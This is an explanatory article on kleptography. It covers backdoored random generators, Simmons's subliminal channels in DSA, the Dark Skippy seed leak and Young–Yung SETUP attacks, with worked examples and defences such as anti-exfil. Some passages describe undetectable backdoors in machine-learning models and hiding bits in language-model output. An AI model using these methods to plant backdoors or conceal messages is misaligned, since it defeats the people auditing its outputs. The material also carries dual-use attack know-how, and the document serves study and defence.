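# Kleptography and Undetectable Backdoors in Cryptography and Machine Learning

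## What a backdoor is and what testing from outside can see

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that gives whoever planted it power over a system without its users' knowledge. In a cryptographic product, that power is usually the ability to read messages or forge signatures that are secure against everyone else. Kleptography is the study of stealing secrets through the normal outputs of a cryptographic system, so that only the thief can read them. The subject began with Young and Yung's concern about sealed hardware in *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography* (1996). Smart cards and the hardware security modules that banks use keep keys inside a casing that nobody can open, and Esslinger points out in *The Dark Side of Cryptography* that the casing hides unwanted activity just as well as it protects the keys.

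Young and Yung (2005) remark in *Malicious Cryptography* that people rarely scrutinise software's code even when it is published. Their example is an open-source signature program in which a researcher found, in 2004, an error that made it possible to recover the signing key from a single signature.

### Keys, signatures and random numbers

In symmetric encryption, the same secret key encrypts and decrypts a message. The usual tool is a block cipher, which encrypts data in blocks of a fixed length (128 bits in AES, the most common one). Both parties need the key beforehand, which is awkward to arrange between strangers. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt.

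RSA is the classic example. The owner picks two large primes p and q, publishes their product n = pq and an exponent e, and keeps secret a number d for which ed leaves remainder 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). A sender encrypts a message m as c = m^e mod n, and the owner recovers it as m = c^d mod n. As far as anyone knows, finding d from n and e requires knowing the factors of n.

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying primes is only a candidate, because nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Its designers want it to be one-way and want it to be infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash.

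A digital signature uses a key pair the other way round. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) states the standard requirement that an attacker who has obtained signatures on many messages of her choice must still be unable to sign a new message.

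Nearly all of this depends on random numbers. Anyone who can guess how a device picked p and q has the private key. Public-key encryption also needs fresh randomness for every message, since otherwise an eavesdropper could encrypt "yes" and "no" under the public key and see which one matches the intercepted message. Many protocols also use a nonce, a number used once. In older versions of TLS, the protocol that secures web pages, the browser and server each begin by sending a random 32-byte nonce, unencrypted. Devices gather unpredictability from their physical surroundings (a thesis by Karthikeyan mentions temperature and the timing of interrupts), and a pseudorandom generator then stretches a short random seed into a long stream of bits.

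Random choices are a good place to hide a backdoor. A user can catch a wrong output by recomputing it from the specification if the algorithm has only one correct output for each input. But when the algorithm may pick any of 2^128 values, all of them are correct, so the user can only test whether the picks look as if they came from the right distribution.

### The distinguishing game

Cryptographers make "looks as if" precise with a game. A referee flips a fair coin and hands a tester either the honest system or the subverted one. The tester examines it in whatever way the rules allow and answers "honest" or "subverted". The tester's advantage is

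|Pr[answers "subverted" given subverted] − Pr[answers "subverted" given honest]|.

A tester who always answers "subverted" is right half the time but has an advantage of 0, because both probabilities are 1. A tester who answers "subverted" for 60% of the subverted systems and 55% of the honest ones has an advantage of 0.05 and is right 52.5% of the time (in general, one half plus half the advantage). The definition uses the absolute value because reversing the answers of a reliably wrong tester makes them reliably right.

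Two systems are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient tester has only a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter n, such as the key length. "Negligible" means that the advantage eventually drops below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. A tester who is right 52.5% of the time and can draw fresh samples could become nearly certain by repeating the test a few thousand times. The definition requires a negligible advantage because such an advantage stays useless after any feasible number of repetitions.

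The definition concerns what happens as n grows, so by itself it gives no guarantee for a product with a 128-bit key. Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues use a concrete version in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, in which no tester running for time t has an advantage above ε. Both versions must limit computing time, because a tester with unlimited time could try all 2^128 keys. At a trillion keys a second, that would take about ten billion billion years.

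Whether a tester can detect a backdoor depends on what the tester may look at. In black-box testing, the tester chooses inputs and observes outputs. In white-box inspection, the tester reads the full code, circuit, or machine-learning model weights. Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability separately for each, and add a weaker form for testers who see only statistics such as a model's average error. A backdoor that is undetectable under white-box inspection is also undetectable under black-box testing, because anyone who has the code can run it.

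A device can evade black-box testing without using any cryptography. In the lecture slides *Kleptography*, Yung notes that a device may misbehave only after it has worked properly for a while, or only once in a thousand uses. If it misbehaves once in a thousand uses, a tester who tries it a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The backdoors that matter most for kleptography are even harder to detect, since they can act on every output and still leave the tester with nothing to find.

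### A generator that its maker can predict

Suppose a manufacturer sells a chip that is supposed to produce random numbers. Inside there is no source of noise, only a block cipher E, a counter, and a key K that the manufacturer chose at random and kept a copy of. The chip's i-th output is

R_i = E_K(i),

the encryption of the number i. The outputs are encryptions of 1, 2, 3 and so on, about as far from random as one can get.

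If the block cipher is secure, no efficient statistical test can tell these outputs from random blocks with a noticeable advantage. Anyone who had such a test could use it to break the cipher, by requesting the encryptions of 1, 2, 3 and so on under an unknown key and running the test on the results. This would count as a break because a good block cipher is supposed to look like a random scrambling to everyone without the key.

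The output is slightly distinguishable from random because a block cipher never maps two numbers to the same block, while truly random blocks occasionally repeat. For q blocks of 128 bits, this gives a tester an advantage of roughly q²/2^129. With 2^40 blocks, about 17 terabytes of output, the advantage is around 2^−49. The manufacturer also has to give each chip its own starting count, because two chips that start from the same count produce the same stream, and a customer who bought both would notice. Each chip also needs memory that survives a power cut, so that it doesn't restart its count and repeat earlier output.

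The manufacturer needs only one block to compute the others. Decrypting R_i under K gives i, so the next output is E_K(i + 1) and the previous one is E_K(i − 1). Blocks are easy to obtain because protocols send nonces in the clear, and a 32-byte TLS nonce is two AES blocks. If the chip generates the nonce and right after it the secret key for the connection, an eavesdropper who holds K can compute that key from the nonce.

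Something very close to this happened, apparently by accident, with ANSI X9.31, a generator designed in 1985 that stayed on the US government's approved list until January 2016. It encrypts the current time and mixes the result with a running seed, always using the same cipher key. Researchers pointed out in 1998 that anyone who learns the key can recover the generator's state, yet the standard never specified how to choose it.

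In *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations*, Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018) reviewed the certification documents of 288 vendors. Of these, 127 gave no information about the random number generator's key, 149 described a safe way of generating it, and 12 documented a key that was fixed in the product. The researchers could get the code for only one of the twelve, the FortiOS v4 system that the security company Fortinet ran on its network gateways. Its key was a test value that NIST, the US standards agency, had published. With that key, they used the nonces in a connection to recover the generator's state in under a second, and then recovered the keys protecting the traffic. An internet scan found more than 25,000 vulnerable machines.

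Cohney and colleagues blame the standards process and do not claim that anybody planted the flaw. Several vendors seem to have made the same mistake independently. Whether the flaw was deliberate makes no difference to testing, though. The products had passed certification, and the researchers stress that no black-box test could have found the problem. They found it by reading the vendors' own documentation (one entry reads "Hard-coded in the module") and by reverse-engineering firmware.

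### Why the attacker wants a public key

In the example, anyone who opens one chip and reads out K gains the same power as the manufacturer. If every chip carries the same K, that person can read every customer's traffic, so a rival intelligence service would only have to buy one unit. Yung sets fixed generators aside because they weaken security for everyone, while attackers want a weakness that only they can exploit.

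Public-key encryption solves this problem for the attacker. The device contains only the attacker's public key, and the attacker keeps the private key. Dodis and colleagues describe a simple way to build such a generator. It uses a key encapsulation mechanism, an algorithm that takes a random number and a public key and produces a ciphertext and a short session key, which the holder of the private key can extract from the ciphertext. The generator feeds in its current state as the random number, outputs the ciphertext, and keeps the session key as its next state. With a suitable scheme, the ciphertexts look like random bits to everyone but the attacker. The attacker can extract the session key from one of them, which reveals the next state, and then predict every later output.

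An engineer who takes this device apart finds a public key, which does not let her use the backdoor. If she also reads the current state, she can predict that unit's future outputs, as she could with any generator, but not the outputs of other units. Young and Yung call a backdoor that others cannot use even after taking the device apart a SETUP, short for Secretly Embedded Trapdoor with Universal Protection.

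Dodis and colleagues prove that a backdoored generator requires public-key cryptography, at least under their definition. Any backdoored generator can be used to build a public-key encryption scheme with random-looking ciphertexts, and any such scheme can be used to build a backdoored generator. Their definition lets the tester see all of the generator's parameters except the attacker's key and the changing state. The counter example does not meet this definition because its parameters include K, so the tester would see K.

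### Detecting, using and disabling

"Undetectable" describes only whether anyone can tell that a backdoor exists. Whether anyone other than the planter can use it and whether a user can disable it are separate questions. An outsider can't detect the backdoor in the counter-based chip, but someone who opens the chip can both see the backdoor and use it. Someone who opens the public-key generator can see that something is wrong, because it contains a stranger's public key, but can't use the backdoor.

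One of the machine learning backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues built has the opposite combination of properties. Even an inspector with all of the model's weights cannot detect it, but an outsider who sees it used can easily copy it. The attacker activates it by adding the same secret change to any input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and add the difference to any other input. Another of their backdoors is what they call non-replicable, meaning that seeing it used does not help an outsider use it, but an inspector who reads the model may well find it.

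Disabling a backdoor does not require finding it first. The chip's owner could combine each output, bit by bit, with random bits from her own source, using exclusive-or. If her bits are truly random and the chip has no access to them before it produces its output, the result is random whatever the manufacturer did. This requires a source she trusts, and if she has one, she may not need the chip.

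Hashing the outputs is a more popular suggestion but a worse one, because the manufacturer can hash its own predictions and look for the match. Dodis and colleagues show that for any fixed post-processing function the saboteur knows in advance, there is a generator that leaks its state through the function bit by bit. Adding a random value to the hash does work against backdoored generators as they define them, provided the designer did not know the value beforehand. Ball, Dodis and Goldin (2023) pursue the same aim in *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* by processing the outputs of several suspect generators together.

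### What "provably undetectable" means

Every proof of undetectability shows that if a certain computational problem is hard, then no efficient tester with a certain kind of access can distinguish the backdoored system from a particular honest one, except with negligible advantage. The claim has no definite meaning unless it specifies the kind of access. For example, the proof for the counter-based chip holds for a black-box tester but not for one who can read K.

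The hardness that hides these backdoors is also always an assumption. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. The signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues needs only that one-way functions exist. Their white-box result for the backdoor with the reusable change needs a more specific assumption, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) write in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that no statistical defence can close the gap unless the assumption is false. Most cryptographers expect these assumptions to hold, and much of modern security already relies on them, but they could still turn out to be false. If someone finds an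 efficient way to tell the disguised randomness from the real kind, auditors could go back and check models that people have been using for years.

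## Hidden messages in digital signatures: Simmons's prisoners' problem

The chip that encrypts a counter exploits the freedom in a random number generator's outputs. Signature schemes have the same kind of freedom. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, worked out how to hide messages in it more than ten years before Young and Yung wrote about kleptography.

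In 1983 Simmons presented the idea as a problem about two prisoners in separate cells who can communicate only through messages carried by the warden's agents. The warden allows this because he hopes to fool one of them with a forged or altered message. The prisoners expect him to try, so they will write only if they can authenticate each message, meaning check that it came from the other prisoner unchanged. The warden suspects that they want to plan an escape, so he insists on reading everything. The prisoners accept this condition and must then plan their escape in messages that seem harmless to him.

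Simmons's solution was to hide the plan in the authentication. He called this a subliminal channel, in which the free choices inside a valid signature or other cryptographic output carry a hidden message.

### Counting missiles without locating them

Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, traces the problem to 1978, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons. The United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviets verify how many Minuteman missiles it had placed in a field of 1,000 silos, without learning which silos held them. The Soviets needed signed reports that the Americans could not forge, while the Americans needed to know that the reports contained nothing else. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues point out in *The Newton Channel* that if a Soviet sensor could also transmit its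 location, the Soviets could use that information in a first strike.

Identifying one silo among 1,000 takes ten bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. The first subliminal channels carried only a couple of bits per message, but five messages at two bits each would be enough.

The United States never used the protocol. According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons said the reason was its high cost, not the flaw he had found. The post's author had been asking readers for two and a half years how the original channel worked, and nobody could tell him.

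Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives a simpler example that hides one bit. Each message has 48 bits of content followed by 16 zeros, and the sender encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. The warden holds the decryption key, so he can read the message but cannot produce a valid one. The sender has two encryption keys, though the warden believes she has only one. They turn the same message into two different ciphertexts, and the warden's key decrypts both to the message he expects. She uses the first key to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The receiver knows both encryption keys, so he can encrypt the message again with each and see which one she used.

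The hidden bit makes forgery easier. With one encryption key, a random 64-bit string passes as authentic with probability 2^−16. A second key doubles the number of valid ciphertexts, which raises the probability to 2^−15. In this design, each hidden bit reduces protection against forgery by one bit.

### The channel in the Digital Signature Algorithm

Simmons then found that some signature schemes can carry a hidden message without this drawback. In the ElGamal scheme, the sender transmits the message and two other numbers, each about as long as the message. By his count, one third of the transmitted bits carry the message, another third protect against forgery, and the remaining third serve neither purpose. He used that last third for a hidden message as long as the open one.

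In 1991 NIST proposed the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), which derives from ElGamal's scheme. It uses a large prime p, a smaller prime q that divides p − 1, and a number g whose powers modulo p repeat after q steps. All three are public. The signer has a private key x and publishes y = g^x mod p. To sign a message m, she computes its hash H(m), draws a random nonce k between 1 and q − 1, and calculates

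r = (g^k mod p) mod q

s = k^−1(H(m) + xr) mod q,

where k^−1 is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k modulo q. The signature is the pair (r, s). Anyone can check it with y, without knowing x or k.

To send a hidden message, the signer uses it as k. A receiver who knows x multiplies the second equation by k and divides by s, which gives

k = s^−1(H(m) + xr) mod q.

He knows every value on the right-hand side. The warden does not know x, and to get k from r he would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem (finding an exponent from the result), which is infeasible for large p and q.

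For example, let p = 23, q = 11, g = 4 and x = 3, and suppose the signer wants to hide the number 7 in the signature on a message whose hash is 5. She sets k = 7. Since 4^7 mod 23 = 8, she gets r = 8. The inverse of 7 modulo 11 is 8, because 7 × 8 = 56 is one more than a multiple of 11. The bracket is 5 + 3 × 8 = 29, which is 7 modulo 11, so s = 8 × 7 mod 11 = 1. She sends the signature (8, 1). The receiver divides 29 by s = 1, reduces modulo 11, and recovers k = 7.

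In practice q has 160 bits or more, which leaves room for Simmons's "couple of hundred bits" in each signature. If the prisoners encrypt the hidden message first, so that k looks like a random number, the warden cannot distinguish their signatures from honest ones unless he can break the encryption.

They need that encryption because the warden can test any guess at k against r, and a correct guess lets him solve the signature equation for x. Using the same k twice also reveals x, as Trail of Bits' *ECDSA* (2020) explains. Suppose the signer in the example also hides 7 in a message whose hash is 2. The signature is (8, 10), and the warden notices that r is 8 again. Subtracting one signature equation from the other gives k = (5 − 2)/(1 − 10) = 7 modulo 11, and then x = (1 × 7 − 5)/8 = 3.

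The channel also works in ordinary software. The conference talk *Making Use of the Subliminal Channel in DSA*, listed on InfoconDB, used a modified copy of GNU Privacy Guard, a widely used encryption program, to exchange hidden messages and to leak secret keys with each signature.

### Receivers who do not know the signing key

A receiver who knows x can also forge the sender's signature. Two prisoners who trust each other may not mind, but Simmons (1994) considers this a shortcoming in *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* and mentions lower-capacity channels that avoid it.

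In one such channel, the signer keeps drawing nonces and computing r until the last few bits of r match the hidden message. The receiver reads the message from those bits. In the small example, the nonces 1, 6, 7, 9 and 10 give an even r, and 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 give an odd one, so a signer who wants the last bit to be 1 needs two tries on average. Each further bit doubles the expected number of tries, so a message of b bits takes about 2^b. Anderson and colleagues put this at about a thousand tries for ten bits, and thirty bits would take about a billion.

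That rules out sending a long message in one signature, but the sender can spread it over many. Ten bits would have been enough for the sensor in the silo. Anderson and colleagues also suggest that a government could hide a few bits about a citizen's arrest record or HIV status in the signature on an identity card. If the sender encrypts the bits with a separate secret shared with the receiver, the chosen values of r look random to everyone else. The method needs only an output that varies unpredictably, so it also works on other outputs, such as text from a language model.

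Simmons had asked whether a wide channel could exist without the sender compromising her signing key. Anderson and colleagues found one in the ElGamal scheme, where the exponents work modulo p − 1, which is never prime for a large p. Suppose p − 1 = qm, where q is a large prime and m is a product of small ones. Anyone can then compute k mod m, because discrete logarithms are easy to compute in the subgroup of order m. The sender sets k mod m to her hidden message and chooses the rest of k at random. But the same calculation lets anyone find x mod m, where x is her private key. The channel carries exactly as many bits as she reveals of her key, so the answer to Simmons's question is only a partial yes.

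This result bears on an old dispute about whether the DSA's designers wanted it to leak. Simmons called the DSA "the most hospitable setting for subliminal communications discovered to date". A senior official of the US National Security Agency (NSA) denied that its design maximised hidden capacity. Anderson and colleagues side with the official because the DSA works modulo a prime q, which rules out the channel they had discovered. But the prime q also partly supports Simmons's view. In ElGamal's scheme, some numbers could not serve as hidden messages, and the receiver could not feasibly recover all of the others, whereas in the DSA every nonce from 1 to q − 1 works. Since the DSA closed one channel but made another more convenient, we can infer little about its designers' intentions.

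### Deterministic nonces

Both prisoners want the channel. The owner of a signing device doesn't, but the device's maker might want it in order to learn the owner's private key, x, which the prisoner who receives the messages already knows. Poelstra (2023), in *Anti-Exfiltration for EC Signatures*, describes a signature as one equation with two unknowns, x and the nonce, k. The prisoner can therefore use x to find k, and a maker who knows k can find x.

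A rigged device could therefore compute each nonce from the message and a secret that the maker also knows. The maker could then recover the signing key from the first signature, while the nonces would look random to the owner. Anyone who extracted the secret from the device could also recover the key this way, so this is not yet a SETUP.

The obvious remedy is to leave the device no choice of nonce. RFC 6979, an internet specification from 2013, gives a fixed procedure for computing the nonce k from the private key and the message hash, so each message has exactly one correct signature. This prevents a device with a poor source of randomness from accidentally repeating nonces or making them predictable.

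It doesn't solve the problem of a dishonest device. An outsider can check that the device followed the recipe only by recomputing k, which requires the private key that the hardware is meant to keep inside. Statistical tests on many signatures won't help either, for the same reason they fail on the counter-based chip.

She could load the same private key into a second device from another maker and compare the two devices' signatures on the same message bit for bit. The disadvantage is that the key is then in two devices, and either could leak it. Asking one device to sign the same message twice is a weaker check. An honest deterministic device returns the same signature both times, so this would catch a device that draws a new nonce each time. But the rigged device described above also computes its nonce from the message, so it would pass.

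### Dark Skippy

A hardware wallet is a small device that stores the private keys for someone's bitcoin and signs payments with them. Many never connect to the internet, and some exchange data with a computer only through memory cards or QR codes. The channel still works without a direct connection, because every payment puts its signatures on Bitcoin's public ledger, where the attacker can read them. Bitcoin's original signature scheme, ECDSA, uses the same equation as the DSA, but with points on an elliptic curve in place of the powers of g.

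Wallets usually derive all their private keys from one master secret, the seed, which the owner writes down as 12 or 24 words, so the seed is more useful to an attacker than any single key. In August 2024 Lloyd Fournier, Nick Farrow and Robin Linus announced Dark Skippy, a way for a wallet with malicious firmware to leak its seed through its signatures. The developers' newsletter Bitcoin Optech (2024) reports that Dark Skippy needs two signatures, while the best earlier method the three knew of needed dozens. A payment that spends coins from two earlier incoming payments contains two signatures, so the owner could lose all their funds after making one payment.

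The device hides pieces of the seed in nonces that it picks from too small a range, and the attacker computes those pieces from the signatures. According to Blocktrainer's *Are hardware wallets insecure because of Dark Skippy*, leaking a 12-word seed takes two signatures, and a 24-word seed takes four.

The three researchers disclosed the attack to about 15 hardware makers before publishing it. Their announcement, reproduced in Honolulu BitDevs' *Dark Skippy Disclosure*, says that nobody had seen the attack in the wild. This is only weak evidence that nobody had used it, because the attack's signatures look normal to everyone except the attacker.

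### Letting the host contribute to the nonce

The defence is to stop the device from choosing the nonce alone. A hardware wallet works with a host, the computer or phone that prepares the payment. Blockstream's *Anti-Exfil* describes a protocol in which the host adds randomness of its own and then checks that the device used it. In the notation of the DSA, the steps are these:

1. The host draws a random number ρ and sends the device a hash of it.
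2. The device picks a starting nonce k₀ and sends back R₀ = g^k₀.
3. The host reveals ρ.
4. The device checks ρ against the hash and signs with the nonce k = k₀ + t, where t is a hash of R₀ and ρ.
5. The host computes R₀ × g^t and checks that this is the value behind r in the signature.

Suppose that in the small example the device chooses k₀ = 7 and sends R₀ = 8, and that t then turns out to be 5. The nonce has to be 7 + 5 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. The host computes 8 × 4^5 mod 23 = 4 and accepts only a signature with r = 4. The device committed to k₀ before t was available to it, so the final nonce is random even if k₀ was not. The host acts as a reverse firewall, which sits on the user's side and re-randomises outgoing messages to destroy hidden information.

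The hash in the first step protects the device from a dishonest host. The device uses this hash to compute k₀, so a host that asks again with a different ρ gets a different k₀. If k₀ stayed the same, the host would know the difference between the two nonces and could solve the two signature equations for x.

The protocol needs an extra exchange of messages, which is a nuisance for people who carry data to their wallet by QR code. *Non interactive anti-exfil (airgap compatible)* (2024) proposes to avoid this exchange by having the host send its random number along with the payment. The device then receives the host's number before it picks its own, so it can try one k₀ after another until r contains the bits to be leaked. This is the narrow channel again, and it still takes about 2^b tries to leak b bits.

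Even the full protocol leaves the device one choice, which is whether to finish. A device could pretend to fail whenever the nonce would not leak the intended bit, and get a new random number each time. This could leak one bit per signature, with about one failure for each. Wally's *Anti-Exfil Protocol*, the documentation of a wallet programming library, tells developers to warn users whose device keeps failing. It recommends that users change vendors, and perhaps move their coins, after about 20 failures over the device's life. By this method, 20 failures would leak roughly 20 bits of a seed that has at least 128.

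The protocol also assumes that the host is honest. If the same attacker controls both the device and the host, the host can skip the check. Bitcoin Optech also suggests requiring signatures from several independent devices for each payment, so that an attacker who learns one device's key still can't spend the money.

Few wallets have adopted the protocol, and Bitcoin Optech knew of only two in August 2024. One is Blockstream's own Jade, and the company's help page, *What is Anti-Exfil and how does it work*, still described the feature in June 2026. The other is the BitBox02, whose Swiss maker introduced it in 2021 as "anti-klepto". Standards may make the protocol more common. Bitcoin Optech's *Exfiltration-resistant signing* lists draft specifications of it from 2026, along with BIP461, which specifies deterministic signing and is meant to help users detect leaks through nonces.

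None of this helps if the seed is easy to guess. On 29 July 2026, thieves began emptying wallets set up with COLDCARD, a popular hardware wallet. Two days later, Bitcoin Optech (2026) put the losses at more than 1,000 bitcoin. The maker, Coinkite, blames a programming mistake from 2021. The firmware had been taking its randomness from a software generator with predictable starting values instead of from the hardware generator. On the Mk3 model, this left each seed with about 40 bits of uncertainty, or roughly a trillion possibilities, instead of 128 bits.

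The mistake went unnoticed for five years, but anyone could exploit it, unlike a kleptographic backdoor. Several developers reproduced the attack almost immediately with the help of AI models. Coinkite's advisory exempts Mk3 owners who added enough randomness of their own when creating the seed, for example by rolling dice at least 50 times.

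## Young and Yung's trapdoors in RSA and Diffie–Hellman keys

The rigged wallets leak keys through their signatures, but a device can also leak a private key before it signs anything. Young and Yung showed that an RSA device can hide the private key in the public key, which the owner then publishes.

### Six conditions and three grades

Young and Yung introduced the SETUP in 1996. A year later, Young and Yung, in *The Prevalence of Kleptographic Attacks on Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, wrote the definition out as six conditions. They compare an honest device C, which follows a public specification, with an altered device C′:

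1. C′ accepts the same inputs as the specification.
2. C′ contains the attacker's public encryption function and computes efficiently with it.
3. C′ does not contain the matching decryption function, which only the attacker knows.
4. The outputs of C′ meet the specification, and the attacker can easily derive bits of the user's secret key from them.
5. Nobody except the attacker can efficiently distinguish the outputs of C′ from those of C.
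6. Someone who discovers the mechanism by taking a device apart still cannot determine past or future keys.

The fifth condition is harder to meet when the tester knows more. An eavesdropper sees only public keys, ciphertexts and signatures, but the device's owner may also know her private key. A SETUP is weak if eavesdroppers can't detect it but an owner who knows her private key can, and regular if she can't detect it either.

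A strong SETUP also withstands an owner who completely reverse-engineers the device between uses. She still can't compute the keys it generates before or after she examines it. If the device applies the SETUP only some of the time, she can't tell which keys it affected.

### Hiding a factor of n inside n

An attacker who knows one of the two RSA primes can get the other by dividing it into n. The device therefore only has to put an encrypted copy of p into the public key, which it does as follows:

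1. It picks a random prime p.
2. It encrypts p, or a seed from which it computed p, under the attacker's public key.
3. It writes the ciphertext down as the leading digits of a number and fills in the remaining digits at random.
4. It divides this number by p and drops the remainder. If the quotient q is prime, it publishes n = pq. Otherwise it goes back to step 3 and tries other digits.

Dropping the remainder lowers the number by less than p. Since p has only half as many digits as n, the leading digits almost always stay the same.

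For example, let p = 9973, and let 27 stand in for the ciphertext (a real one would be far longer). The device appends six random digits and gets, say, 27041586. Dividing by 9973 gives 2711 with a remainder of 4783. Since 2711 is prime, the device sets q = 2711 and publishes n = 2711 × 9973 = 27036803, which begins with 27. The number 2711 is one of 15 primes that would give an eight-digit n beginning with 27.

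The attacker needs only the public key. He reads off 27, decrypts it to get 9973, and divides n by 9973 to get 2711. A reverse engineer can read the same digits and know that they encrypt p, but the device contains only the encryption key. To learn p, she would have to break the attacker's encryption or factor n without the backdoor.

Advances in factoring eventually made the attacker's encryption in the 1996 backdoor breakable. *A Space Efficient Backdoor in RSA and Its Applications* (Young and Yung, 2006) explains that about half the bits of n can carry a ciphertext, so the 1996 version for 1,024-bit keys had to use a 512-bit RSA key for the attacker. That may have offered some security in 1996, when the largest number factored in the record had 430 bits, but by December 2003 the record was 576 bits. Someone who opened one device could then factor the attacker's key and recover the private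 keys of every other customer.

### Leaking a Diffie–Hellman secret

The Diffie–Hellman key exchange lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over a public line. They use a public prime p and a public number g. Alice picks a secret c and sends g^c mod p, and Bob picks a secret d and sends g^d mod p. Each raises the other's number to their own secret power, so both get g^(cd) mod p. As far as anyone knows, an eavesdropper who sees only g^c and g^d cannot compute this number when p is large and well chosen.

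A device in this exchange sends only g^c, so there are no spare digits for a ciphertext. Young and Yung have the device secretly use the same number for a second key exchange with the attacker. The attacker picks a private key X and puts the public key Y = g^X in the device. In its first exchange, the device picks a random c1, sends g^c1 as usual, and keeps c1 in memory. Before its next exchange, it computes Y^c1 and derives its new secret c2 from the result.

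The attacker intercepts g^c1 and raises it to the power X. This gives the same number, since (g^c1)^X = (g^X)^c1 = Y^c1. He can now derive c2 and compute the key that the device and its partner agree on in the second exchange.

If p = 23, g = 5 and X = 6, then Y = 5^6 mod 23 = 8. When the device picks c1 = 3, it sends 5^3 mod 23 = 10. It then computes 8^3 mod 23 = 6. The attacker computes 10^6 mod 23 and also gets 6.

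If the device simply used 6 as its next secret, an owner with access to her secrets could detect the backdoor. She knows c1 = 3 and c2 = 6, so she can take the cube root of 6 modulo 23, which is 8. Other pairs of secrets also give 8, so she will conclude that it is somebody's public key. Young and Yung's 1996 attack on ElGamal signatures has this problem, because owners can work out their nonces from their private key. Young and Yung therefore class it as a weak SETUP.

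### The full version of 1997

The complete attack adds three fixed secret numbers, a, b and an odd W, and a function H with a secret seed. The device also flips a coin, which gives t = 0 or t = 1. It then computes

z = g^(c1 − Wt) × Y^(−a·c1 − b) mod p

c2 = H(z).

The attacker computes r = (g^c1)^a × g^b and divides g^c1 by r^X. The result is z if the coin gave 0. If the coin gave 1, he also has to divide by g^W to get z. To find out which candidate is z, he applies H to each, raises g to the result, and compares it with the number the device sent in the second exchange.

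Suppose the small example uses a = 2, b = 1, W = 3 and t = 1, with all arithmetic modulo 23. The device computes z = 5^0 × 8^−7 = 2. The attacker computes r = 10^2 × 5 = 17 and r^6 = 12. His first candidate is 10/12 = 20, and his second is 20/5^3 = 2, which equals z.

The constants a and b disguise the relation between c1 and z, so the roots that the owner computes no longer all give the same number. The coin and W remove a subtler pattern in whether z is a square modulo p, which is easy to check. In the small example, Y = 8 is a square, since 10^2 = 8, so every power of Y is also a square. Without the other terms, z could take only 11 of the 22 possible values. Because W is odd, the coin makes z a square exactly half the time, whatever c1 is.

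Young and Yung call a and b an extra precaution, because the secret seed of H is enough to keep the owner from noticing anything. A reverse engineer who reads the seed and the constants gets past that protection. But to find c2 from the transmitted messages, she still has to compute Y^c1 from Y and g^c1, which is the same problem that protects Diffie–Hellman itself.

Young and Yung measure a SETUP attack by its leakage bandwidth, which is (m, n) if the attack leaks m secrets over n outputs. This attack leaks one secret over two outputs, so its bandwidth is (1,2). A device that derives each new secret from the previous one would leak every secret except the first.

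### Other systems that output a power of g

The same mechanism works wherever a system reveals g^k mod p for a random k. An ElGamal ciphertext begins with such a number. People normally use ElGamal to send a short symmetric key, with which they encrypt the message itself. A rigged program can derive that symmetric key from z, computed with k in place of c1, so the attacker can read the message from a single ciphertext, which is (1,1)-leakage. Young and Yung also classify their (1,2) attack on ElGamal encryption as a strong SETUP, because no efficient way to recover k from a ciphertext is known, even with the private key, so the owner has no values of k to test.

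A DSA signature contains r = (g^k mod p) mod q, which is too short to determine g^k mod p. But anyone who verifies a signature computes g^k mod p before reducing it modulo q. The attacker verifies the first of two signatures, uses that value to find the nonce of the second, and solves the second signature's equation for the private key x.

The device can also send 160 arbitrary bits over the same two signatures. This averages 80 bits of the key and 80 arbitrary bits per signature, compared with about 14 bits in Simmons's narrow channel. The attack requires the maker to know in advance which p, q and g the user will choose, because the attacker's public key has to be a power of the same g.

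The attack on DSA is a regular SETUP but not a strong one. An owner can compute her nonces from her private key. If she has also read the seed and the constants out of the device, she can check whether each nonce follows from the previous one. ElGamal signatures have the same problem, and Young and Yung left open whether a strong SETUP exists for them.

### What can give the device away

These definitions concern the device's output, but a tester can also measure how long the device takes to produce it. About one in 355 numbers of 512 bits is prime, so an honest RSA device needs up to a few hundred tries to find each prime. An earlier RSA SETUP that drew its primes from the correct distribution needed roughly the square of that many tries. A customer who timed it against an honest device would probably notice the difference.

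Young and Yung's 2006 version brought the number of tries back to the normal order of magnitude. It also solved the problem of the attacker's short key by replacing RSA encryption with Diffie–Hellman on elliptic curves, where much shorter numbers are secure. The device picks a random number k, multiplies a public starting point on the curve by it, and puts the product in scrambled form into the leading bits of n. It also multiplies the attacker's public key, another point on the curve, by k, and this second product determines the top half of the bits of p. The attacker uses his private key to compute the second product from the first. He then finds the rest of p with an algorithm by Don Coppersmith that factors n given half the bits of one prime. The hidden data is short enough to fit even in a 768-bit key.

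A typical elliptic curve would have introduced a new pattern, though, because only about half of all numbers are the x-coordinate of a point on it. A tester who knows the mechanism could unscramble the leading bits of many keys and check whether they always give a valid point. An honest key passes this check about half the time, so 20 honest keys would all pass only about once in a million attempts. Young and Yung therefore use a pair of related curves, called twists, chosen so that every number is an x-coordinate on one or the other.

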